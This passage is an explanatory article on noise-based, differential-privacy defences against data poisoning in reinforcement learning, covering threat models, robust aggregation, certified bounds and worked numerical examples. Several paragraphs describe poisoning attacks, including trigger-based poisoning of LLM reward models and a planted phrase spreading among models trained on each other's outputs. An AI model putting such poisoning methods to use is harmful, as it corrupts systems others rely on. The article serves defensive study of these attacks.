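# Noise-based defences against corrupted participants in reinforcement learning

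## Reinforcement learning with untrusted participants

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make decisions from the rewards that follow them. Robots, self-driving cars and chatbots learn partly this way. Training data often comes from outside parties, such as a hospital with treatment records, a fleet of other people's vehicles, or paid raters. The operator of the system usually cannot check that all participants are honest, and some may deliberately send false data, which researchers call poisoning.

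One family of defences limits how much any single participant can change the result. The operator caps the size of each contribution, and someone adds a calculated amount of random noise. How well this works depends heavily on who adds the noise and whether a corrupted participant can still act afterwards.

### The learning loop

At each time step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t$ and lands in a new state $s_{t+1}$. For a warehouse robot the state might be its position and battery level, the action a direction, and the reward 1 for each parcel delivered. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that picks an action in each state. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard names for the records this produces: one step $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1},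 r_t)$ is a transition, and the sequence of transitions in one episode is a trajectory. Training looks for a policy with a high expected total reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In most current systems the policy is a neural network with thousands or billions of adjustable parameters. The learner uses recent trajectories to estimate a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction in which a small change would raise the expected reward fastest. It adjusts the parameters slightly in that direction and repeats the process.

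In online learning, the agent acts in its environment while it learns, so each version of the policy gathers the data for the next. Researchers often measure the agent's performance by regret, the reward it loses while learning compared with acting optimally from the start. Offline learning uses only a dataset that somebody else's policy collected earlier. It suits medicine and driving, where trial and error could hurt people, but the operator must largely trust the dataset.

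### How one false reward spreads

Suppose a delivery agent can take one of two routes. The left route gives a reward of 1.0 on every trip and the right route gives 0.6. The agent tries each once, keeps a running average for both, and from then on takes the route with the higher average. Someone falsifies the first left-route reward so that it arrives as 0. The averages are now 0 and 0.6, so the agent goes right and never collects the true left-route reward that would correct the mistake. It loses 0.4 per trip for as long as it runs. If a fixed schedule had sent the agent down each route fifty times before it compared them, the same false reward would have lowered the left average only to 0.98, and the agent would still have chosen the left route.

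Real algorithms explore, which can correct this mistake. If the agent takes the left route on every tenth trip, two visits with honest rewards raise that route's average to 0.67, and the agent recovers after about twenty trips. But a participant who keeps supplying the rewards can falsify them on those visits too. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, a 2026 paper on wireless networks, describes a similar attack. Whenever the agent's recent results look good, the attacker flips the sign of the reward or shrinks it, and the agent learns that its best actions are harmful.

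This dependence of the data on the policy separates reinforcement learning from tasks such as training an image classifier, where the pictures stay the same whatever the model does. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give it as a reason why reinforcement learning needs its own defences in *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*. Agents that plan ahead using a learned model of how their environment responds have a further weakness, because a small error in that model compounds over each step of the plan (*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, 2026).

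### What a participant may control, and to what end

The narrowest kind of access is to a finished dataset. An attacker who edits stored transitions leaves the neighbouring steps unchanged, so Liu and colleagues measure the attack by the number of transitions changed, added or deleted. Attacks during data collection are harder to measure because a false step alters everything that follows in the episode, so for these Liu and colleagues count whole trajectories.

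In federated reinforcement learning, a server sends the current policy to many agents. Each agent runs the policy in its own environment and sends back a gradient update rather than the raw data, and the server averages the updates into a new policy. Fang, Wang and Gong (2025) note in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* that a malicious agent can corrupt its own trajectories and compute an update from them, or send the server an arbitrary vector. If the server uses a plain average, one such agent can skew the result.

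For language models, human raters compare two answers and mark the better one, and developers train a reward model to predict these preference labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives examples of poisoned labels that teach the reward model to prefer harmful answers whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. Replacing the raters with an automatic check of the final answer prevents this attack, but outside contributions can still be unsafe. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) had four models, one of them malicious, train on one another's solutions to mathematics problems. The malicious model's solutions were correct but contained a planted phrase. Because the method gives each solution a single score, a correct answer reinforced every word in the solution, including the planted phrase. Within about 40 rounds of training, the honest models produced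 the phrase in nearly all of their solutions.

Agents can also advise each other, for example on which action looked best in a given state. *More Than Privacy* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of cleaning robots that share what they know about a floor, where one robot shares false information.

The worst-case assumption is that a participant is Byzantine, meaning it may send anything, of any size, and may collude with others. Chen and colleagues assume that a fraction $\alpha$ of the participants are Byzantine and that the server does not know which.

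The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes attacks meant to degrade a model's overall performance from attacks meant to change its behaviour in a few chosen cases, often only when a trigger is present. General failure tends to show up in ordinary performance figures, but a robot that drops parcels only beside a certain sign can pass every routine test. NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". NIST's best-known example of poisoning outside the laboratory is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that updated itself from conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users corrupted it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down.

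### Differential privacy

The noise-based defences borrow their mathematics from differential privacy, which began as a way to publish statistics about a group of people without exposing any one of them. It applies to a randomised procedure $M$ that takes in a dataset and returns an outcome. Here the procedure is training with noise and the outcome is a policy. Take any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one contribution. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

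$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Swapping one contribution for another can raise the probability of any result to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its original value, plus a small allowance $\delta$. The same inequality holds with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. It applies whether or not the swapped contribution is honest, so a privacy guarantee can also limit how much one contribution influences the result.

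The factor grows quickly with $\varepsilon$, from about 1.65 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ to 148 at $\varepsilon = 5$. NIST reports that the 2020 US Census release used $\varepsilon = 19.61$, which corresponds to a factor of more than 300 million. Such a setting may still protect people's records tolerably well in practice, but it provides no useful worst-case limit on what a hostile participant can do.

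The definition of one contribution also matters. Dwork and Roth noted in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014), the standard textbook, that most of the privacy literature deals with a single static database, but an agent that learns online has no such database. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) therefore treats each user's trajectory as one contribution and requires that changing it barely affect the final policy or the actions other users receive. The requirement excludes the actions chosen for that user, since a useful recommendation must depend on the person receiving it. Researchers call this version joint differential privacy.

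### Four ways of adding noise

The amount of noise a quantity needs depends on its sensitivity $\Delta$, the most that one contribution can change it. The average of 100 rewards, each between 0 and 1, has a sensitivity of 0.01.

The Laplace mechanism adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The noise has scale $\Delta/\varepsilon$, so the average of 100 rewards at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ gets noise of scale 0.02. The mechanism satisfies the guarantee with $\delta = 0$.

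The Gaussian mechanism draws its noise from a normal distribution and requires a $\delta$ above zero. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma\Delta$, and for $\varepsilon$ below 1 a noise multiplier of $\sigma = \sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}\,/\,\varepsilon$ is enough. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, $\sigma$ is about 9.7, which for a single number means more noise than the Laplace mechanism adds. Gaussian noise works better for long lists of numbers such as gradients, because it scales with the straight-line length of the change, while Laplace noise scales with the sum of the changes in all the entries. With 10,000 entries, the sum can be 100 times the length.

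When the output is a choice, such as which action to recommend, adding a number to it makes no sense. The exponential mechanism instead gives each option $\phi$ a score $q(\phi)$ and picks it with probability proportional to $\exp(\varepsilon q(\phi) / 2\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is now the sensitivity of the score. If there are two actions with scores 10 and 6, and $\Delta = \varepsilon = 1$, the better one is picked about 88% of the time.

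In randomised response, each respondent answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability $p = e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ and gives the opposite answer otherwise. Anyone who knows $p$ can correct for the flips on average. If a share $y$ of the reported answers is yes, the estimate of the true share is $(y - (1-p))/(2p-1)$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, $p$ is about 0.73, so a reported 60% gives an estimate of about 72%. Dividing by $2p-1$ also magnifies the effect of any answer that somebody falsifies after the flip, which becomes a serious problem with preference labels.

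### Central and local noise

Under central noise, participants send their real contributions to a server, which combines them and then adds noise once. Everyone has to trust that server. NIST, in a series of posts on differential privacy, warns that the guarantee covers only the program's output and gives no protection if someone breaks into the machine that holds the data. Under local noise, each participant adds noise before sending anything. This removes the need to trust the server but reduces accuracy, as OpenDP's *The Local Model* explains.

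For the average of 100 rewards, central Laplace noise at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ has a standard deviation of about 0.03. If all 100 participants add their own noise instead, each must hide a number that could lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the noise left in the average has a standard deviation of about 0.28. With $n$ participants, this standard deviation is $\sqrt{n}$ times the central one, so the gap widens as the group grows.

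Noise added by the server covers every contribution, including malicious ones, whereas with local noise the operator relies on participants to follow the procedure. A corrupted participant can leave the noise out, or add it and then overwrite the result.

### Averages that resist bad values

Many defences combine noise with robust aggregation, which merges contributions so that a few bad values cannot move the result far. For example, if four honest agents report 2, 4, 5 and 7, and a fifth reports an extreme value, the median is still either 4 or 5.

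| Rule | Fifth value is 500 | Fifth value is −500 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 103.6 | −96.4 |
| Median | 5 | 4 |
| Trimmed mean (drop one value at each end) | 5.33 | 3.67 |
| Geometric median | 5 | 4 |

The mean is the sum of the values divided by their number, so a single lying agent can move it anywhere. The median is the middle value. The trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. If it discards at least as many values at each end as there are bad values, any bad value that survives lies within the range of the honest ones. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) makes this precise in a lemma. But if two agents out of five report 500 and the rule drops only one value at each end, the result can jump to about 170.

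The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median can give different results for gradient updates, which are lists of numbers. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value separately in each position. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to all the updates. For the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which leaves the parameters unchanged even though every agent proposed a change. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

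Attackers can also exploit defences that treat each position separately. *SpectralKrum* (2025) describes malicious updates that are small in every coordinate yet large overall. For example, an error of 0.01 in each of 10,000 positions produces a vector of length 1. The geometric median is calculated from whole vectors, and *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) proves a bound on its error that does not grow with the number of positions. With one bad update in five, the median is at most 2.67 times as far from the honest mean as the honest updates are on average. The protection therefore weakens as the honest agents' updates differ more from one another.

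### Certificates and tested defences

A defence can withstand known attacks but fail against a new one. FedPG-BR, an aggregation rule for federated reinforcement learning, accepts only updates that are close to the median update in direction and length. It resisted existing attacks well when Fang and colleagues examined it, so they designed a new attack that aims to change the direction of the combined update. On Cart Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the new attack reduced the average reward under FedPG-BR from 500 to 101.4.

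A certificate is a computed guarantee against every attack of a stated size, including attacks not yet invented. Fang and colleagues obtain one by splitting the agents into separate groups, training one policy per group and choosing each action by a vote among the policies. A malicious agent can affect only its own group's vote, so if the winning action leads by four votes to one, a single malicious agent cannot overturn it. A certificate's certified radius is the largest number of corrupted contributions it covers.

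Certified radii are often small. The main experiments used 30 agents in five groups, so even a unanimous vote certifies an action against at most two malicious agents. With nine malicious agents, the voting scheme still scored 500 on Cart Pole under the new attack. That is encouraging, but the certificate does not cover nine malicious agents, so the evidence is a test result like those FedPG-BR once had.

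Certificates based on noise also exist for finished models, but noise on a deployed policy's observations addresses a different threat: tampering after training.

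## How noise limits what a participant can change

Poisoning acts during training, so the noise that counters it must be added to the training updates. Before the noise is added, clipping limits the length of each update. For example, if a server averages the updates of 100 agents and scales down any update longer than $C = 1$ to that length, replacing one honest update with a hostile one moves the average by at most 0.02. This maximum occurs when both updates have length 1 and point in opposite directions.

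This limit holds for a single update. The shifted policy then collects the next batch of data, the honest agents compute their gradients from it, and the shift can grow. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the parameters of a clean run and a poisoned run after $t$ updates. If each update adds a push of at most $u$ and multiplies any existing difference by at most $g$, then

$$d_{t+1} \le g\,d_t + u, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_T \le u\,\frac{g^T-1}{g-1}.$$

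With $u = 0.02$, the drift can reach 2 after a hundred updates if existing differences keep their size, or 52 if they grow by 5% per update.

One response is to calculate the drift directly, as Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) do in *Abstract Gradient Training*. Their method tracks a region containing every set of parameters that training could have reached under the permitted tampering. It needs no noise, and the result applies to the actual trained model. But the region must allow for the worst case at every step, so it can be much larger than the region an attacker could actually reach, and the method may fail to certify a safe model. Adding noise gives a guarantee that does not depend on $g$.

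### Why noise stops the pushes from compounding

Without noise, training on a given dataset always produces the same policy. A clean run and a poisoned run produce two different policies, and even a small difference between their parameters may mean very different behaviour. Adding noise means that each run can produce many policies. For example, if a parameter's new value would be 0 in the clean run and 1 in the poisoned run, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 50 gives two bell curves that share 99.2% of their area. Almost any value the server publishes is then about as likely to come from the clean run as from the poisoned one.

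To extend this to many updates, we can compare a clean and a poisoned run that have published the same policies so far. The honest participants behave the same way in both, because their data depends only on the current policy and their own environments. Only the corrupted participant's contribution differs, and clipping caps that difference, so the next noisy update has nearly the same distribution in both runs. Even if the poisoned run produces an unusual policy, the clean run could have produced it with nearly the same probability, and the same argument applies to the next update. Privacy researchers call this adaptive composition. The bounds on the difference at each update add up to a bound for the whole run, and calculating it doesn't involve $g$.

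The argument holds only if the attacker does not know the future noise values. It still holds if the attacker knows the dataset, the learning algorithm, the noise distribution and every policy published so far.

This limit also holds only if the attacker influences honest participants solely through the published policy. A corrupted car that blocks a road changes what other cars experience, and clipping the corrupted car's update does not prevent this. *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes* (Yang-Zhao and Ng, 2024) describes the privacy version of this problem. In a close community with a very contagious flu, either nearly everyone is ill or nobody is, so a noisy count of cases still reveals whether Alice is ill. The noise hides only whether her record was in the sample. By the same reasoning, noise limits the effect of a false report from Alice, but not the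 effect of her infecting her neighbours.

Anything computed from a differentially private policy has the same guarantee, as long as the computation doesn't use the raw contributions again. This property is called post-processing. It holds because, for any calculation $f$ on the policy, the policies for which $f$ gives a result in $S$ form a set, and the definition already covers every set of policies. The guarantee therefore extends to the actions the policy takes and the reward it earns, but an operator who fine-tunes the finished policy on the unclipped data loses it.

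### The guarantee on reward

In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) used this overlap of distributions to bound an average. Liu and colleagues applied the bound to policies. Suppose the expected total reward $J(\pi)$ always lies between 0 and $b$. Let $J$ be its average over the policies that noisy training might produce from clean data, and $J'$ the same average when one contribution is corrupt.

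The proof relies on a way of computing averages from tail probabilities. If a robot delivers 0, 1 or 2 parcels with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 1.1. This equals the probability of at least one parcel, 0.8, plus the probability of at least two, 0.3. For a quantity that varies continuously, the sum becomes an integral:

$$J = \int_0^b \Pr[J(\pi) > t]\,dt .$$

For every $t$, the policies with $J(\pi) > t$ form a set, so differential privacy applies to it. Writing $\pi'$ for a policy trained on the poisoned data,

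$$J \le \int_0^b \big(e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[J(\pi') > t] + \delta\big)\,dt = e^{\varepsilon}J' + b\delta .$$

Rearranging gives the central result:

$$J' \ge e^{-\varepsilon}(J - b\delta).$$

With $b = 1$, $J = 0.80$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, one corrupted participant cannot bring the average below 0.72. The same proof applies to the shortfall $b - J(\pi)$, which also lies between 0 and $b$, and gives $J' \ge b - e^{\varepsilon}(b - J) - b\delta$. This raises the lower bound in the example to 0.78. When rewards can be negative, for instance because collisions are penalised, Liu and colleagues bound the positive and negative parts separately.

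The operator may have only poisoned data and so be unable to measure $J$. Even then, the inequality implies that if the measured average is $J'$, clean training would have averaged at most $e^{\varepsilon}J' + b\delta$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a measured average of 0.72 means that one corrupted participant has lowered the average by at most 0.08.

The bound is most useful against targeted attacks, because an operator cannot measure a failure without knowing what triggers it. If noisy training on clean data has a 0.001 probability of producing a robot that drops parcels beside a certain sign, then at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ one corrupted participant can raise that probability only to about 0.0011, plus $\delta$. The bound holds for every sign, including those nobody has thought to test.

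All these statements concern the distribution of policies. An operator who trains once deploys a single draw from that distribution, which may be terrible even if nobody attacked. Liu and colleagues therefore train 50 policies, each with fresh noise, and estimate $J$ from 500 games, ten per policy. If the 500 results were independent, the standard statistical bound they use would limit the error to $0.087b$ at 99.9% confidence. Ten games played by the same policy are not fully independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

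### The Rényi version

Rényi differential privacy measures the overlap in another way. Let $f$ and $f'$ be the probability densities of the trained policy with clean and with poisoned data. The procedure satisfies Rényi DP of order $\alpha > 1$ with parameter $\varepsilon$ if

$$\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\int f'(\theta)\left(\frac{f(\theta)}{f'(\theta)}\right)^{\alpha}d\theta \;\le\; \varepsilon ,$$

and likewise with $f$ and $f'$ exchanged. The fraction is the factor by which the probability of a given policy changes. A high order gives more weight to the rare policies for which this factor is large.

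Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, converts the definition into a statement about any set $S$ of policies:

$$\Pr[\pi \in S] \le \big(e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\pi' \in S]\big)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

The rest of the proof goes as before. Integrating over the sets with $J(\pi) > t$ and applying Hölder's inequality once more gives $J \le b^{1/\alpha}(e^{\varepsilon}J')^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$, and solving for $J'$ gives

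$$J' \ge e^{-\varepsilon}\big(b^{-1/\alpha}J\big)^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)} .$$

This bound has no $\delta$. The operator can calculate it for many values of $\alpha$ and keep the best result, because the bounds all hold at once.

The Rényi parameter is easy to compute for Gaussian noise. Two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, whose centres lie $1/\sigma$ standard deviations apart, have a Rényi parameter of $\alpha/(2\sigma^2)$. The parameter for a series of noisy steps is the sum of the parameters for each step.

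### Colluding participants

Differential privacy as defined so far covers one changed contribution. For $r$ colluding participants, imagine changing the clean dataset into the poisoned one by replacing one contribution at a time. Each replacement can multiply a probability by $e^{\varepsilon}$ and add $\delta$, so after $r$ replacements the guarantee has become

$$\left(r\varepsilon,\ \frac{e^{r\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta\right).$$

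By group privacy, when $\delta = 0$, the average reward with $r$ corrupted participants is at least $e^{-r\varepsilon}J$, so each additional one multiplies this lower bound by $e^{-\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it takes at least seven corrupted participants to halve the average reward. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the bound cannot rule out a single one halving it.

For Gaussian noise, it is better to treat a group of colluders as one large participant. If $r$ colluders all push in the same direction, the clipped sum moves $r$ times as far as it would with one. The Rényi parameter is proportional to the square of that distance, so it grows by a factor of $r^2$.

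*Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) uses a different formula for training on random batches. It is based on the probability that a batch contains at least one corrupted item, $1-(1-q)^r$, where $q$ is the share of the data in each batch and $r$ is the number of corrupted items. This is a reasonable approximation when batches are tiny and rarely contain two corrupted items. It fails when every contribution enters every step ($q = 1$), because the formula then gives the same result for five colluders as for one, although five separately clipped contributions can shift the update five times as far.

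### Sizing the noise

The designer sets the clipping limit $C$ first, since the noise is proportional to it. If $C$ is too small, clipping also shortens honest updates and slows learning. A larger $C$ requires more noise for the same protection.

Published noise multipliers follow two conventions. Adding or removing one contribution changes a clipped sum by at most $C$, but replacing one can change it by up to $2C$. Someone who assumes a sensitivity of $C$ when the attacker can replace a contribution will calculate a Rényi parameter four times too small.

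The number of participants determines how much noise the operator can add without hiding the signal. Suppose clipping limits each update to length $C$, and the noise has a standard deviation 50 times the most that replacing one participant can change the average. With 100 participants, that standard deviation is $C$ in every parameter, which hides the signal. With 10,000 participants it is only $0.01C$ per parameter, but in a policy with 10,000 parameters the noise vector still has a typical length of $C$, the same as the longest allowed update.

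Each step adds to the Rényi parameter, so doubling the number of steps $T$ doubles the parameter. Keeping it constant then requires $\sqrt{2}$ times as much noise.

With subsampling, each step uses only a random fraction $q$ of the contributions. A corrupted participant is absent from most steps, and when the noise multiplier is large, the Rényi parameter per step falls by a factor of about $q^2$. But an average over fewer contributions is also more sensitive to each of them. If the operator keeps the noise in the average the same, these two effects roughly cancel, and the remaining benefit is less computation. The calculation also assumes that the server draws the sample, because a participant that can volunteer for every round has the same influence as without subsampling.

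### A worked example

Suppose training takes 100 steps, every participant contributes to every step, and the server adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation 50 times the sensitivity of one participant. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and noisy training on clean data yields an average reward of 0.80.

Each step has a Rényi parameter of $\alpha/(2 \times 50^2) = 0.0002\alpha$. A hundred steps make $0.02\alpha$, and with $r$ colluders the total is $0.02\alpha r^2$. The floor is therefore

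$$J' \ge e^{-0.02\alpha r^2}\, 0.80^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)} .$$

The second factor becomes tiny if $\alpha$ is too small, and the first becomes tiny if $\alpha$ is too large. The floor is highest at $\alpha = 1 + \sqrt{\ln(1/0.80)/(0.02r^2)}$, which is 4.34 for a single corrupted participant. The floor is then $e^{-0.087} \times 0.80^{1.30}$, or about 0.69.

| Corrupted participants | Best $\alpha$ | Floor on average reward | Exact worst case |
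|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.34 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2.11 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.33 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The last column shows that the inequality somewhat overstates the worst-case loss. For Gaussian noise without subsampling, the worst case has an exact formula, $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.80) - 0.2r)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of $x$. The Rényi inequality also covers subsampling and other kinds of noise. By either calculation, ten colluders can eliminate most of the reward.

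If the operator wants to guarantee at least half the clean reward, the certified radius in this example is three participants. That figure depends on the accounting method, which adds up the privacy loss over the 100 steps. The next table compares four accounting methods for one corrupted participant, with the same noise and a total $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$ where the method needs one.

| Accounting | Total $\varepsilon$ | Floor on average reward |
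|---|---|---|
| Add up the $\varepsilon$ of each step | 11.4 | 0.00001 |
| Advanced composition | 7.2 | 0.0006 |
| Add Rényi parameters, then convert to $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Add Rényi parameters and use the Rényi inequality | – | 0.69 |

Adding the values of $\varepsilon$ assumes that the worst case occurs at every step. Advanced composition, a standard theorem, accounts for bad luck at some steps partly cancelling good luck at others. Rényi accounting measures this cancellation more precisely for the noise in use. The certified radius in this example is zero with any of the first three methods.

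Liu and colleagues also obtained stronger certificates from the Rényi inequality than from $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ in all their settings. In this example, though, the difference between the last two rows comes mostly from the tiny $\delta$. A small $\delta$ makes sense for privacy, where it may represent a complete leak of someone's records. Here $\delta$ reduces the reward by at most $b\delta$, and with $\delta = 0.1$ the third method gives a floor of 0.67.

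More noise can lower the floor, because it can reduce $J$, the reward that clean training achieves under the same noise. Suppose that doubling the noise in the example lowers $J$ from 0.80 to 0.70. The floor for one corrupted participant falls from 0.69 to 0.64, while the floor for five rises from 0.25 to 0.40. An operator therefore has to decide how many corrupted participants to plan for before choosing the noise. The drop in clean reward can be severe. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, on the video game Breakout, the clean score fell from 389 to 103 at the highest noise level.

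### Early certificates

The first results of this kind concerned supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Ma and colleagues scored the trained model by how far it is from the attacker's goal. They proved that changing $k$ training items cannot reduce this score below $e^{-k\varepsilon}$ times its original value. Reducing the score by a factor of $\tau$ therefore requires changing at least $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\tau$ items. If $\delta$ is above zero, the protection is weaker, and changing a finite number of items might reduce the score to zero.

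They also built attacks against two private learning methods, one that adds noise to the training objective and one that adds noise to the finished model. The attacks worked once the attacker could change enough items, but they did less damage than the theoretical bound allows. The bound may be loose, or stronger attacks may exist, and the experiments don't show which.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, extended the idea to models trained by many users. The server clips each update, adds up the results, adds Gaussian noise and divides by the number of users. Because the noise is central, the guarantee holds whatever a malicious user sends. They also analyse a version with local noise, in which each user clips and adds noise during its own training. This limits the effect of poisoned examples as long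 as every user runs the training procedure correctly.

They bound the attacker's cost from below and above. The lower bound limits how successful $k$ malicious users can be, as in Ma and colleagues' result, and the upper bound gives the least damage those users must do.

They also certify individual predictions. Suppose the model gives its preferred class an average confidence of $F_A$ and the runner-up $F_B$. With $\delta = 0$, $k$ malicious users can lower the first to no less than $e^{-k\varepsilon}F_A$ and raise the second to no more than $e^{k\varepsilon}F_B$. The preferred class therefore stays ahead as long as

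$$k < \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{F_A}{F_B}.$$

With confidences of 0.7 and 0.2 and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the certificate covers two malicious users. Adding noise to reduce $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 would raise this to six if the confidences stayed the same. But the extra noise also brings the confidences closer together, and if they move to 0.45 and 0.40, the certificate covers no malicious users. Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in tests on images and tweets: moderate noise strengthened the certified predictions and heavy noise weakened them. The model tolerated fewer malicious users when the honest users' data differed more.

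A guarantee about average performance does not stop an attacker from targeting one particular input. In *Enhancing the Antidote*, Liu and colleagues addressed this problem for models trained on a single central dataset. They train many copies of a model with fresh noise, take a vote among them on each input, and search for the largest number of changes to the training items that could not overturn the vote. If the top two classes are too close to separate statistically, the method abstains. On three standard image datasets, it certified predictions against more than twice as many poisoned examples as earlier methods. The same reasoning applies to a policy's choice of action in a single state. Liu and colleagues later certified such choices for agents that learn from stored data.

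### Participants who lie for their own benefit

Some participants have no wish to damage the policy and simply want it to favour them. A driver might report false travel times to keep traffic off the road outside the house. The same inequality limits what such a person can gain. Let a participant's benefit from the final policy lie between 0 and $b$, and let $U$ be its average after an honest report and $U'$ its average after the best possible lie. Since $U \ge e^{-\varepsilon}(U' - b\delta)$, the gain is

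$$U' - U \;\le\; (1 - e^{-\varepsilon})\,b + b\delta \;\le\; (\varepsilon + \delta)\,b .$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a participant who lies gains at most a tenth of the largest possible benefit. McSherry and Talwar made this observation about auctions and similar procedures in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007). Economists call a procedure with this property approximately truthful. McSherry and Talwar also noted that the protection extends to coalitions, which follows from group privacy. The survey *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) defines differential privacy as a limit on how much one person's report can change anybody's expected benefit.

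Yang-Zhao and Ng apply the result to an agent that manages an epidemic. At each step, the agent receives the shares of people in a sample of $N$ who are susceptible, exposed, infected or recovered, and decides whom to quarantine. Someone who fears a lockdown might hide an infection. One false answer changes two of the four shares by $1/N$ each, so the sensitivity is $2/N$, and a trusted data collector adds Laplace noise of scale $2/(N\varepsilon)$ before passing the shares to the agent. With 10,000 people and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the noise is about 0.2 percentage points.

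The limit applies to each report separately. If the same person reports at 100 different steps, advanced composition gives a total $\varepsilon$ of about 5.9 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$, which barely limits that person's combined influence. But in a large population, few people are sampled that often.

Noise limits what participants can lose by lying as well as what they can gain, so those with any other reason to lie may still do so. Huh and Kandasamy (2024) solve this with a penalty in *Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning*. In one of their examples, a seller sets each day's price from buyers' earlier bids. Honest bidding is best on any single day, but over many days buyers can get the algorithm to lower its price by bidding low at first and missing a few purchases.

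In their design, the seller usually follows a learning algorithm that satisfies differential privacy in each round. With a small probability $\lambda$, the seller instead uses a rule under which any lie costs the liar at least $\beta$. Honesty is each buyer's best strategy, provided the others are honest, if

$$\frac{\lambda\beta}{4\eta} \ge A ,$$

where $\eta$ is the privacy parameter of each round and $A$ measures how many future rounds a buyer effectively cares about. The proof works backwards. In the last round a lie brings no future benefit and risks the penalty, so buyers are honest. In the round before, the possible future gain is too small to outweigh the penalty, and so on back to the first round. A saboteur who does not mind the penalty can still lie, but the limit on each report's influence applies to saboteurs too.

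The learning algorithm, Hedge, picks each option with a probability that grows exponentially with its past success. It is an instance of the exponential mechanism, so it needs no extra noise. If $A$ grows like $T^h$ over $T$ rounds, the regret grows like $T^{(1+h)/2}$. When buyers look only a fixed number of rounds ahead ($h = 0$), the seller's regret is on the order of $\sqrt{T}$. The guarantee disappears as $h$ approaches 1, and Huh and Kandasamy prove that some such loss is unavoidable. If a single buyer takes part in every round and values all rounds equally, any method that posts prices and keeps this buyer honest has a worst-case regret of at least $T/4$.

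## Offline learning from poisoned game and robot data

Noise-based defences face the fewest obstacles when the dataset is fixed, because the operator holds every contribution before training starts and a corrupted participant cannot act once the operator begins training with noise. Liu and colleagues tested this case on two Atari video games and a simulated running robot. They trained policies with noise and computed two kinds of certificate, one for the agent's action in a given state and one for its average reward over whole games. They compared the results with COPA, an earlier method that splits the data into parts instead of adding noise.

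### Training with noise

The training procedure depends on whether the operator expects an attacker to change single transitions or whole trajectories. For transitions, Liu and colleagues use the sampled Gaussian mechanism. At each step, the learner draws a random batch and computes one gradient per transition. It scales down any gradient longer than $C$, sums the gradients, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry of the sum before updating the policy. Each game's dataset has 2 million transitions and a batch has about 32, so a given transition enters training about once every 62,500 steps.

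The noise is much larger than the signal at any one step. The sum of the 32 clipped gradients has a length of at most $32C$, while at $\sigma = 2$ the noise vector in a network with a million parameters typically has a length of about $2{,}000C$. Training can still work because the noise points in a new random direction each time and largely cancels over many thousands of steps, while the gradients from unpoisoned data tend to point in similar directions.

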